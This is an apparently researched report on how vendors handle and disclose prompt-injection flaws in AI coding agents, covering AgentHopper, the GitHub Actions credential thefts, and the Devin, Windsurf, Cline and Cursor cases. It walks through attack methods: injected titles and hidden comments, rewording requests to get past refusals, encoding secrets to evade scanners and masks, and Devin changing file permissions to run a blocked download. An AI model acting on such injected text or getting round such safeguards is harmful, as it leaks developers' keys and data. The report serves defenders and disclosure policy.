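Rehberger's demonstration virus, AgentHopper, depended on several vendors having unfixed flaws at the same time. Hidden text in one project hijacked whichever of four coding agents read it, then copied itself into the developer's other projects. A colleague who opened one of those projects with a different agent would spread it further. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* explains that the virus used flaws in Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro, which the vendors have since patched. Rehberger tested it with a safety switch that asked for his approval before it changed a project.

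According to the dates in the table, AWS fixed Amazon Q's file-search flaw two days after releasing Kiro, so developers who updated promptly were exposed to both products' flaws at once for about two days. If AWS had taken 44 days to repair Amazon Q, the overlap would have lasted all 17 days that Kiro was vulnerable. Developers who did not update could have spread the virus for much longer.

### How a repair fails

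#### A reworded prompt

In Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, Rehberger gives an example of the rewording that Bargury warned about. The model refused a direct request to fetch a developer's access token but complied when he described the token less plainly. OpenHands then masked the token in its output, so he had the model encode it first. Both defences were in place before he began testing, but a vendor that responded to his report by adding another refusal or mask could expect the same result. He recommended blocking images from untrusted sites, which would stop this leak however the model wrote the token.

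#### A second leak route

Claude Code Action lets Claude Code work automatically on GitHub projects. Anthropic had removed passwords and similar secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but had not applied that protection to its file-reading tool. Microsoft (2026) found that the agent could use this tool to read the same secrets from a system file. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to sensitive system files.

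Amazon Q had several exploitable flaws at the same time. AWS fixed the file-search flaw on 17 July 2025, but a developer who installed that update the same day remained exposed to the DNS leak for another 12 days. AWS released both fixes as ordinary updates, so a customer could easily have thought that the first one had solved the problem.

The same type of flaw can also return in another of the vendor's products. Microsoft repaired SearchLeak in the business version of Copilot five months after it fixed Reprompt in the consumer version. Varonis found both flaws, and each let an attacker steal data after a single click on a link. The Next Web reported that the business version's additional safeguards did not stop the attack. In August 2025, AWS repaired a flaw in Kiro that let injected text start a malicious add-on without the user's approval. The flaw that Wiz reported in Amazon Q in April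 2026 also let add-ons start without approval.

#### A regression

A regression is a fault that returns after a repair or appears because of a later change. Cursor's fix of 29 July 2025 was meant to stop diagrams from loading outside images. On 3 October, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), which describes an image leak through the same diagram feature in version 1.6 and earlier. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) links the leak to an earlier Cursor advisory. Customers who had updated in July were still exposed, whether this was a regression or the first repair had missed a variant. The fix window would be 95 days instead of 29 if it ran until the second notice.

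A new model can also introduce a flaw, as Google found with Gemini, so a vendor that relies on a model's refusals has to repeat its security tests whenever it changes the model.

#### Checking the repair

The researcher who tests the email assistant's fix should reword the hidden text and try every other tool that can send something out of the mailbox. They should repeat each attempt enough times to catch an attack that works only some of the time.

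A patch that stops attackers from planting new instructions in an agent's memory does not necessarily delete the old ones. Before Microsoft repaired CoSnitch, the planted instructions survived password changes and new devices, and the only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand, according to UNU. A researcher who tests a fix should therefore also check an account that she attacked before the fix.

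## Informing users through advisories and legal reports

Customers who learn of a flaw need to find out whether they have an affected version, whether they must do anything, and whether anyone attacked them before the fix, since a repair cannot undo an earlier attack.

The email assistant's vendor can cover most of this in a short advisory. All versions of the add-in before the day-41 release have the flaw, and customers whose computers don't update automatically have to install that release. Past attacks are harder to find because the stolen message left as an ordinary forwarded email. The advisory should give the date when the flaw first appeared and suggest that customers search their sent mail from then on for unfamiliar addresses. If the hidden text also told the assistant to delete the sent copy, perhaps only the vendor's logs would show the theft. Customers who find a stolen message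 have to replace any password or key in it.

### How a flaw gets a CVE

Companies that use hundreds of products rarely read every vendor's advisories. They rely on scanners, which compare installed software with lists of known flaws, mostly identified by CVE numbers. The CVE Program authorises several hundred organisations to issue these numbers. Most are vendors that cover their own products, so the vendor usually decides whether a flaw in its product gets a CVE. The vendor first reserves a number without publishing any details of the flaw. When it announces the flaw, it publishes a record describing the problem and listing the affected versions.

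The CVE system developed around software that customers install. A list of affected versions is of little use to customers of a hosted assistant, so its vendor may easily see no purpose in a CVE. Under the programme's rules since 2024, issuers must not refuse a CVE solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. Microsoft's SearchLeak flaw has a CVE, although Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

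Prompt injection is also hard to cover in a CVE record, which normally names a version that no longer has the flaw. Anthropic could name one for the DNS leak in Claude Code because it changed which commands needed approval. But if the weakness is that the model follows instructions in untrusted text, every version has it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* places such flaws in a grey zone, closer to emergent model behaviour than to bugs in code. A vendor that considers the behaviour expected has even less reason to issue a CVE, since that would concede it is a vulnerability.

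Nobody has a reliable count of AI flaws that lack a CVE. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community that works on AI security, publishes quarterly round-ups of incidents, but the share of entries with a CVE is a poor measure. Its first round-up of 2026, covering 1 January to 11 April, is not exhaustive and includes attacks in which AI was only the attackers' tool. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one of these, a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to automate their work. The breach did not require a flaw in either chatbot, so there may have been no chatbot flaw to assign a CVE to. The project selected only six cases for its second-quarter round-up, too few to estimate a rate.

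### One attack on three GitHub integrations

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects, for example whenever someone proposes a change to the code. Many projects use it to run AI agents that review changes or answer bug reports. These jobs often hold secret keys, which the agent needs to reach its model and post on GitHub. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write text that the agent will read.

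Aonan Guan, who also found one of the faults in Claude Code's network filter, used this arrangement against three vendors. He describes the attacks in Guan (2026), *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. He began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. The tool copied the title of each change straight into Claude's prompt and did not limit the commands Claude could run. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run a command and return the output as a security finding, which the tool then posted as a comment.

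Guan reported this to Anthropic in October 2025. According to Lyons's report for The Register, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026), Anthropic asked whether the trick could also expose more sensitive data, such as access keys, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the vulnerability's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10.

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, to try the method on other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action answers bug reports and reads the comments beneath them. The researchers added a comment with a fake "trusted content" section that told the agent it could share its keys, and the agent posted its Gemini key publicly. Google paid $1,337.

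GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. It works on bug reports that a developer assigns to it, and GitHub had given it three extra defences. A filter removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, a scanner looked for secrets in the code it submitted, and a firewall limited the sites it could contact. Guan put his instructions in a part of the bug report that GitHub does not display, so the developer who assigned it saw only a harmless request. The filter did not cover other programs running beside the agent, and a command that lists running programs also revealed their secrets. Encoding the list hid the secrets from the scanner. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, so the agent could submit the encoded list as a proposed change, and an attacker could download it from there.

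GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with the filter's code, extracted from the product, which showed that GitHub had meant to keep these secrets from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

| Product | Bounty | What the vendor changed | Reason the vendor gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | The tool is not designed to withstand prompt injection |
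| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's standing prompt | None reported |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | No change announced, though GitHub was exploring tighter limits | A known limitation of the architecture |

When Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, none of the vendors had issued a CVE or an advisory, and none of them answered Lyons's questions. The reasons in the table help explain why the repairs were so modest, but they are much weaker reasons for not telling users. If a vendor does not expect to remove a weakness, its users have to guard against it themselves, which they can do only if they know about it.

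#### What the user of an old version could have known

Some projects use one fixed version of a tool, often to keep a hijacked update from reaching them. Guan told Lyons he knew some users still had a vulnerable version. Without a CVE, a scanner would not have warned them, and their security staff had no advisory to track.

The owner of such a project could have learned of the risk by rereading Anthropic's documentation after November. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* warns users that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks". The warning, as Lyons quotes it, advises them to review only changes from people they trust and to require approval before jobs run for outside contributors. An owner who followed this advice would have kept most strangers out. But few people reread the instructions for a tool that already works, and the quoted passage does not mention that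 a finder had stolen keys this way.

Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used, but he pointed out that another command retrieves the same secrets. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds that he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, so the attack still works in principle, though nobody has shown that it works in practice. An honest advisory would have explained that the new version was only slightly safer and that users' settings mattered more. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs that outsiders start by proposing changes from their own copies of the code. Owners who had overridden that default were most at risk, and an advisory could have identified the setting to check.

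The owner would also have had trouble finding out whether anyone had attacked the project. An attacker can give the proposed change an ordinary title again, close it and delete the agent's comment. The stolen keys also appear in the job's log, but GitHub deletes logs after 90 days by default. Someone who read about the attack on 15 April could check only as far back as mid-January, although Anthropic had known of the flaw since October. An advisory in November would have reached owners while the logs from October still existed and could have prompted them to replace their keys.

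### Silent fixes on hosted products

A vendor that fixes a flaw on its own servers can reasonably argue against disclosing it. Customers who often receive notices that require no action could learn to ignore the ones that do. A notice can also point attackers to the same weakness elsewhere, as news of Reprompt could have done for SearchLeak, the similar flaw in the business version of Copilot.

Publishing a flaw is fairly safe once the vendor has fully repaired it on its servers, because no patch gap remains. Customers depend on the vendor to find out whether they lost data, because the vendor holds the logs. If the vendor can identify every victim from those logs, private messages would achieve most of what a public notice would. After a prompt injection attack it often can't, because a hijacked agent uses the same tools and permissions as in normal work. A vendor that cannot rule out theft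 should notify everyone who used the feature while it was vulnerable.

A vendor has a better reason to withhold details if its repair is only partial. Google's new instructions left the Gemini agent with the same tools as before, Guan told SecurityWeek, so publishing the attack's exact text would give others a draft to reword. But the vendor can leave out that text and still disclose the affected feature, the dates, the data at risk and the settings that reduce the danger. If it has not yet repaired a similar product, it can wait until it has fixed both. Neither reason justifies permanent silence about a flaw that could have exposed customers' data.

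### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and hardware that companies sell in the EU. Most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report certain flaws and incidents began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirmed that day. Manufacturers must report them to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team through a single online platform.

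| Step | Flaw that attackers are using | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on the reporting duties gives the same deadlines. The 14 days start only when a remedy exists, so the reporting rules do not limit how long the manufacturer takes to produce one. After becoming aware of an exploited flaw, the manufacturer must inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them what they can do about it, but the rules set no fixed deadline for this. If the manufacturer does not inform users in good time, the response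 team may do so instead.

The 24 hours start when a manufacturer becomes "aware". According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, the Commission's guidance of July 2026 ties that word to the EU's guidelines on personal data breaches. Under those guidelines, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the information can come from a customer's complaint or a news story. The duty also covers products that the manufacturer no longer supports, which helps people who use old versions. A vendor that routinely closes prompt injection reports as expected behaviour may be slow to notice that one of them describes a real attack.

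#### Most reported flaws fall outside the duty

TechTarget explains that the reporting duty applies to flaws that attackers have used in a real attack, not to those the manufacturer fixes first. A researcher's demonstration does not count. If Guan had reported his three attacks after September 2026, the vendors would not have had to notify anyone unless they learned that an attacker had used the method. Most of the flaws that Rehberger and others reported in 2025 would have fallen outside the rules for the same reason.

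Finders can still report such flaws voluntarily, since the Act lets anyone notify a national response team or ENISA of a vulnerability. These authorities must protect the confidentiality of the information they receive. If a flaw is already going through coordinated disclosure, the response team may delay passing a notification to its counterparts in other countries. A manufacturer's legal report therefore does not necessarily end the secrecy the manufacturer agreed with a finder.

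The gap narrows in December 2027, when manufacturers that release a security update must also start publishing a description of the flaw, the products affected, the severity and the steps users should take. Manufacturers may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update. The duty lasts for the product's support period, which is normally at least five years. For the products covered, this will make fixing flaws without telling users much harder to defend.

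#### Whether hosted AI services count

The Act's coverage depends largely on what the customer installs. Orrick reads the Commission's non-binding guidance as generally excluding software that users only access remotely. But when a manufacturer supplies an app, the Act also covers the servers behind it if the app needs them to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the server software or had it developed.

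The email assistant would therefore fall under the Act together with its servers, because customers install an add-in. A chatbot used only in a browser probably would not, but it probably would if its maker also offered a phone app that relied on the same servers. If a small company's add-in calls another firm's language model, the company has no reporting duty for that firm's servers, because it did not develop them. Medium-sized and larger cloud providers have separate obligations under an EU directive on network security, whether or not the Act covers them.

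Of the three GitHub integrations, Copilot Agent seems the least likely to be covered by the Act, since it runs on GitHub's own infrastructure. Anthropic and Google provide theirs as free code that projects add to their own jobs. The Act usually doesn't cover free open-source software, but Orrick notes that such software can count as a commercial product if the company uses it to earn money from other products or services. Both integrations need a key to a model that the company sells access to, so a regulator could argue that the Act covers them. The Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

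### The US directive BOD 26-04

In the United States, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, requires some customers, the civilian federal agencies, to deal with known flaws in their systems by set deadlines. The deadline depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already used, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. In certain cases, according to CISA's announcement (2026), an agency must also check whether someone broke into the system before it installed the patch.

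The order relies heavily on CVEs. CISA's catalogue identifies flaws by their CVE, and for every CVE, CISA publishes its answers on all the factors except public exposure. The flaw in old copies of Claude Code Security Review has no CVE, so an agency with one of those copies would have no such answers to look up, and its scanner would probably never flag the flaw. The agency would find nothing in CISA's data about acting quickly or checking for stolen keys, although Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10.

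The directive binds contractors only if their contracts require it. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for government use, applies similar rules to hosted services that sell to federal agencies. It had planned to make its new rules on handling vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, but brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 to match the directive. Providers that miss that deadline can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a correction plan.

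Under FedRAMP's rules, providers judge whether a flaw is exploitable and reachable from the internet, so the rules can cover a flaw in a hosted AI product even if it has no CVE. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence that attackers can't. This assumption suits prompt injection, because hidden text is easy to send in bulk. FedRAMP lets a provider reduce the risk instead of fully removing the flaw, for example by preventing attackers from automating the attack. An email assistant's vendor could therefore turn off automatic forwarding, even though the model would still obey the hidden text.

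## When the vendor stays silent or declines to fix

Suppose the email assistant's vendor had never replied. On day 10 the researcher would still have a working attack and no sign that anyone had read her report. A written deadline settles when she publishes, and some organisations shorten theirs for vendors that don't reply. She still has to decide what to do before that date and how much to reveal on it. She could try another channel, involve a coordinator, give the vendor more time, warn users without explaining the attack, or publish everything.

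When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the researcher at least has a decision she can contest and quote. Silence is harder to deal with because she cannot tell whether engineers are working on the flaw or never received her report.

### Four coding tools

Finders have published dated accounts of silence from the makers of four AI coding tools.

Devin is an agent that Cognition runs on a separate computer in the cloud. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* shows that a GitHub issue could send Devin to a website he controlled, where it downloaded and started a program that gave him remote control of its machine. When the machine refused to run the file, Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes how he also got Devin to send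 out the access keys that users store with it.

Windsurf is a coding editor that Cognition now also runs. According to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, text in a source file could make its agent put a developer's passwords into a web address and open that address without asking. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* and HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) report similar leaks caused by instructions in a file's name and in a project's introductory file, respectively.

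Cline is an open-source coding agent, and the flaw was in how its developers ran their own project. From 21 December 2025, they had Claude sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions for Claude in the title of a bug report. Claude's job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal Cline's publishing keys, which also worked for ordinary releases.

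Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes a flaw in the Cursor editor that did not involve a language model. When a developer on Windows opened a folder, Cursor searched for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in places that included that folder. If a stranger had put a program with Git's file name there, Cursor ran it. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator.

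| Product | Finder | Reported | Vendor's response before publication | Published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Rehberger | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then nothing | 6 August 2025 | 122 days |
| Windsurf | Rehberger | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledged, then nothing | August 2025 | About 3 months |
| Windsurf | Tenable | 15 July 2025 | Several replies, no fix | 14 October 2025 | 91 days |
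| Windsurf | HiddenLayer | 1 August 2025 | None | 17 October 2025 | 77 days |
| Cursor | Mindgard | 15 December 2025 | Report closed, reopened, then nothing | 14 July 2026 | 211 days |
| Cline | Khan | 1 January 2026 | A ticket number | 9 February 2026 | 39 days |

None of these vendors had announced a fix when the finder published. The cases are weak evidence of how often vendors go silent, because finders who eventually get a helpful answer rarely write about it.

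### Trying another channel

Mindgard wrote to the address in Cursor's security.txt file on 15 December and again three days later. Cursor promises to acknowledge reports within five business days but did not acknowledge either message. On 13 January Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact, and a reader mentioned Cursor's head of security, who replied two days later. An automated step had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty programme, so the first month of silence was accidental.

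Khan reported the vulnerability on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting feature and Cline's security email address. He wrote to a developer on 8 January, after another researcher had raised the matter in Cline's Discord chat, and messaged the chief executive on X on 18 January. His last email, on 7 February, got only a ticket number in reply. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), an account of the incident, lists monitoring of the security address and of GitHub reports among the improvements Cline was still making, which suggests that nobody had been watching either. A finder who gets no reply should try a different kind of channel and not just resend the message, because the inbox may be unread.

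A vendor may ask a finder to report through a bounty platform, which may impose confidentiality rules. Windsurf answered Tenable's second email by asking it to use HackerOne. Tenable replied that it could not, and Windsurf agreed the same day to continue by email. A finder who does not want to accept a platform's confidentiality rules can ask to continue by email too.

A finder can also reach a vendor through its paying customers. Rehberger advised Windsurf's customers to ask their account managers about the flaws. A vendor that ignores a stranger may well answer a company with hundreds of licences, but the finder must first tell customers that something is wrong.

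### Bringing in a coordinator late

None of the six accounts mentions a coordinator such as CERT/CC, though a vendor's staff may take a message from one more seriously than a message from an unknown researcher. A coordinator can also publish its own notice, so customers don't have to rely on the finder alone.

A coordinator needs time to help. An attacker struck Cline 27 days after Khan's report. If Khan had turned to a coordinator after 15 days without a reply, under the rule Anthropic now uses, the coordinator would have had 12 days to reach someone at Cline. Under Mindgard's rule, which requires at least 30 days of attempts to reach the vendor, the coordinator would not have started until after the attack.

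An intermediary can do little if the vendor won't answer it either, as the Cursor case shows. HackerOne's staff closed Mindgard's report as out of scope, reopened it when Mindgard objected, reproduced the flaw and delivered the report to Cursor on 20 January. In March they told Mindgard that they had contacted Cursor again, and on 1 April they had no news. HackerOne runs the programme for Cursor, whereas a coordinator can publish on its own authority and so has more leverage, though it still cannot repair the product.

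Outsiders can at least supply a CVE number when the vendor does not. The Hacker News (2026) checked all 33 advisories that Cursor had published and found none for this flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) shows that the security company VulnCheck prepared the record, which credits Mindgard. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) dates the record 17 July, three days after Mindgard's post, and rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10. A finder who expects to publish without the vendor's help can ask an outside issuer for a CVE number in advance. Tenable had a CVE number ready for its Windsurf advisory.

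### Giving the vendor more time

In these cases extra time seems to have helped users very little. Mindgard asked Cursor for updates four times between 16 February and 1 April, got no answer, and then waited another 104 days. Cognition did not answer Rehberger's questions about dates and coordinated publication for four months. A finder who followed Cognition's request to wait for the fix could have waited indefinitely.

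The risk that others would find the same flaws was high. Within nine weeks, three teams told Windsurf that its agent would send secrets to a web address without asking. Leaks of this kind were common in 2025, so researchers and attackers both knew what to look for. Khan saw Cline's nightly release job fail between 31 January and 3 February in a way that matched the traces of an attack tool he had written and published. He published his findings on 9 February, though an ordinary 90-day deadline would have kept him quiet until 1 April. The signs of an attack alone would have justified publishing early.

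Delaying disclosure protects users even less when the flaw is already public. On 12 October 2025, OX Security told Windsurf and Cursor that their editors contained an old copy of Chromium, the open-source browser engine. According to BeyondMachines' *Security researchers report critical security flaws in Cursor and Windsurf IDEs*, OX demonstrated one known flaw in it and counted 93 others that neither company had patched. Windsurf had not replied. Cursor answered that users crashing their own editor was out of scope, although OX maintained that the same memory error could let an attacker run code. Anyone can read about the flaws that newer versions of Chromium fix, so a long delay before disclosure would have protected hardly anyone.

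### Warning users without giving the attack

In August 2025 Rehberger explained which of the Windsurf agent's tools leaked data and how the company could repair them, but he withheld the injected text because the flaws were still open. After nearly three months without an answer, he heard from Windsurf around the time of his second post. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* reports that the company promised fixes without giving a date, and he withheld a video demonstration as well. That post covers the agent's long-term memory, in which an attacker could store instructions for later conversations. Users who read it could immediately check their stored memories for entries they did not recognise.

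Windsurf was no more responsive to other finders. On 5 September it told Tenable that it was still thinking about a solution. It had not replied to HiddenLayer's 1 August report by 18 September, or by publication a month later. Tenable and HiddenLayer then published complete instructions for similar leaks, so Rehberger's decision to withhold a working example kept one from attackers for two months at most.

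A limited warning works best when customers can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works. The researcher with the email assistant could write that a stranger's message can make the assistant forward private mail, and advise customers to turn off sending until the vendor fixes the flaw. Cursor's users, however, had to know which file name to block, and that name revealed most of the attack.

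#### What Windsurf repaired

Windsurf's agent now usually asks before it opens a web page, the fix that both Tenable and Rehberger had proposed. In 2026, rhyannonjoy tested how the agent reads long pages, for reasons unrelated to security. *Key Findings for Cascade's Web Search Behavior, Explicit @web* records a request for approval in 58 of 66 runs and does not explain the other eight. A November 2026 copy of Cognition's *Web and Docs Search in Windsurf Plugins* includes a stricter rule for companies whose administrators turn off web search, under which employees must approve every page and cannot choose to allow all requests. A June copy of Cognition's *Web and Docs Search* does not contain that rule.

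Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, a profile from August 2026, still says that Windsurf can read pages without approval. The profile relies on findings from 2025, so the trials are better evidence, but they don't show when the change arrived or cover the leak through images. HiddenLayer also published a worse flaw in October 2025, which let attackers use injected text to read and change files anywhere on the computer. OpenCVE's entry for that flaw, *CVE-2025-62353* (2025), lists no solution or workaround from Windsurf.

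### Publishing everything

In Mindgard's post, Aaron Portnoy calls full disclosure "the nuclear option". He once ran the Zero Day Initiative, so he knew the arguments for giving vendors more time.

Cline responded within half an hour of publication and Cursor within a day. Publication may have had much less effect on Cognition. Rehberger published the attacks on Devin with screenshots of the injected text and advised users not to give Devin sensitive data or connect it to a company network. A year later, Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks* still listed unrestricted internet access as the default and mentioned no fixes for his findings. The profile relies on published documents, so Cognition may have fixed some of the leaks without announcing it.

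Customers can use a working example to check their own exposure. After Mindgard's post, the security team at one company suspended the use of Cursor. Press reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying that Cursor had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before publication, but Cursor had published nothing that the team could rely on. According to NIEREIN (2026), in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, the customer used Mindgard's details to run a test it could not have run without them. It planted the file from Mindgard's example in a recent version, and Cursor no longer ran the file. In August, Cursor confirmed in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026) that the code had changed.

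The same details help attackers, and a researcher can reduce that risk by publishing a harmless test instead of the attack. For the email assistant, the researcher could publish a message that makes it send the word "test" to the user's own second address. Someone skilled could turn this into a real attack, but anyone who just copied it would steal nothing.

She should also repeat the attack on the current version just before publishing. The Hacker News found that Mindgard's last test, on 30 April, used Cursor 3.2.16, while the release available in July was 3.11. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, confirmed that the firm had not tested any newer version. Customers therefore could not tell from the post whether their version was affected.

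### Who harmed Cline's users

On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Khan had published his post eight days earlier, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the events in that order, which makes it easy to blame him for the attack.

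The attacker had started earlier. Michael Bargury, the critic of private prompt injection reports, reconstructed the dates in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), using an archive of public GitHub activity and an AI tool. He found that an unknown account had opened a bug report containing injected instructions on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. The instructions named the same invented helper program as test reports that Khan had written on 2 January in a copy of the Cline project. Khan told Bargury that this copy had been public until recently.

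Bargury concludes that the attacker had probably been watching Khan's GitHub activity. Other researchers had already described the general weakness, so someone could have found the flaw in Cline without Khan, but the invented name makes a coincidence unlikely. In an update that the AI Incident Database quotes, Khan stressed that he tested only on the copy.

Khan's post also came too late to explain the theft. An attacker who planted files in the cache had to wait for the nightly job to load them, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes of the post. Suspicious failures in the nightly job had already begun on 31 January.

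Cline's silence made the theft possible. It had the report for 27 days before the attack, and later took half an hour to remove the jobs the report described. An incomplete repair then made the unauthorised release possible. Rizwan writes that staff deleted the wrong key for npm, the service that distributes the command-line program. They checked a management page, which showed no active keys although the stolen one still worked. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held valid Cline keys, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every key, and the mistake became clear only after the unauthorised release.

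Khan's post limited the damage because it led Cline to replace the keys for the two marketplaces that distribute its editor extension, which had about 5 million installs. The correspondent had also claimed to have one of those keys, and Cline did replace them correctly on 9 February. The unauthorised release contained no malware, and Bargury thinks a bounty hunter made it as a demonstration. A criminal with a key for the extension could have done far more harm.

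The public test copy was Khan's own mistake. A finder who keeps a flaw secret has to keep her test projects private for just as long, especially when the vendor's silence prolongs the wait.

### Cursor's shared responsibility

Cursor gave its reasons on 15 July in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It said that customers decide which projects and tools to bring into the editor, and that Cursor provides controls to help them. Its bounty generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious material already being there. It added that this flaw affected only Windows, and only folders containing a program with that exact name. It recommended that customers who work with risky projects use Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor admitted that it had not told Mindgard its decision promptly.

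Part of this is reasonable, since no editor can make a stranger's code safe to run, and a developer who builds and starts a malicious project has taken that risk. Cursor may also choose what its bounty pays for. But in Mindgard's example, the developer had only opened a folder. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) argues that a vendor can share responsibility with users only for decisions its software shows them. By that test, Cursor was responsible for fixing the flaw, because it showed the developer nothing before it ran the program.

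Workspace Trust is a weak answer because Cursor leaves it off by default and its restricted mode disables the AI features. Windsurf recommended the same kind of protection to Tenable, which objected that the product is no longer an AI coding assistant once its AI is disabled. Mindgard also said Cursor had not shown that restricted mode stops the search for Git. That doubt was reasonable. According to The Hacker News, the security firm Cymulate found that GitHub's command-line version of Copilot ran a planted program before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

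Other companies have taken responsibility for fixing the same fault. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, a helper program for Git, ran planted copies of Git in the same way, and it received a CVE and a fix. Garraghan told The Hacker News that Microsoft's VS Code, on which Cursor is based, does not have the flaw. In its August update, Cursor wrote that the editor now ignores any copy of Git inside the opened folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Before the fix, customers could only avoid unfamiliar projects, which is hard for developers, whereas Cursor could remove the danger for everyone by changing where the editor looked for Git.

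Cursor's position was not unusual. Cymulate reported similar flaws in several AI tools and published its findings in June 2026. GitHub paid for the report but lowered its severity, and Google accepted its report but released no patch. OpenAI closed the report about its Codex app, reasoning that an attacker who can replace Git already controls the computer, although the reported attack needed only a downloaded project. Cursor closed the report about its command-line tool after eight days. By July, attackers could already read about this kind of flaw in AI tools, so Mindgard's post that month gave them less new information than it would have in January.

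### Telling a slow vendor from a silent one

In the first week, a vendor that will go silent can look the same as one that will decline to fix. Cognition and Windsurf both acknowledged Rehberger's reports and then ignored him. A reply that addresses the details of a report is a better sign that the vendor has considered the flaw than an acknowledgement is. On 5 September, for example, Windsurf's reply to Tenable named a protection that it thought reduced the risk.

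Whether a vendor ever writes first is also a clue to whether it is working on a fix. After the exchange about channels, Windsurf wrote only in reply to Tenable, and neither of its two replies contained a date. It did not answer Tenable's last two messages, on 2 and 9 October. Engineers fixing an intermittent attack usually need something from the finder, such as the model's version or a test of their patch, so a vendor that has asked nothing for two months has probably not started. The finder can ask which release will contain the fix, since a vendor with a plan can answer that in a sentence.

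While waiting for a reply, a finder can also look at what the vendor publishes. On 13 February Cursor announced a fix for another Git-related flaw, which the security firm Novee had reported. Three days later Mindgard asked for an update on its own report and got no reply. Cursor evidently had people handling flaws, so a lack of staff does not fully explain the silence. Its July statement suggests that it had already judged the report out of scope without telling Mindgard. When a vendor is fixing flaws that other people reported, the finder should stop asking for updates and ask whether it intends to fix hers, adding that she will treat no answer as a refusal.

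Other finders' accounts also help. By mid-October 2025, published accounts said that Windsurf had left several teams waiting. Similarly, in August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Cline* described an image leak in the product that was still open.

The strongest evidence for whether to give a vendor more time is what it does to protect users before the full repair is ready. Cline could switch off its bug-sorting job in half an hour. A vendor that turns off the dangerous feature in the first week and then needs four months to rebuild it is slow, but a finder can safely give it more time. If a vendor leaves the feature running and offers no date for a fix, extra time mostly benefits anyone else who has found the flaw.

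## Whether AI-assisted attacks justify shorter deadlines

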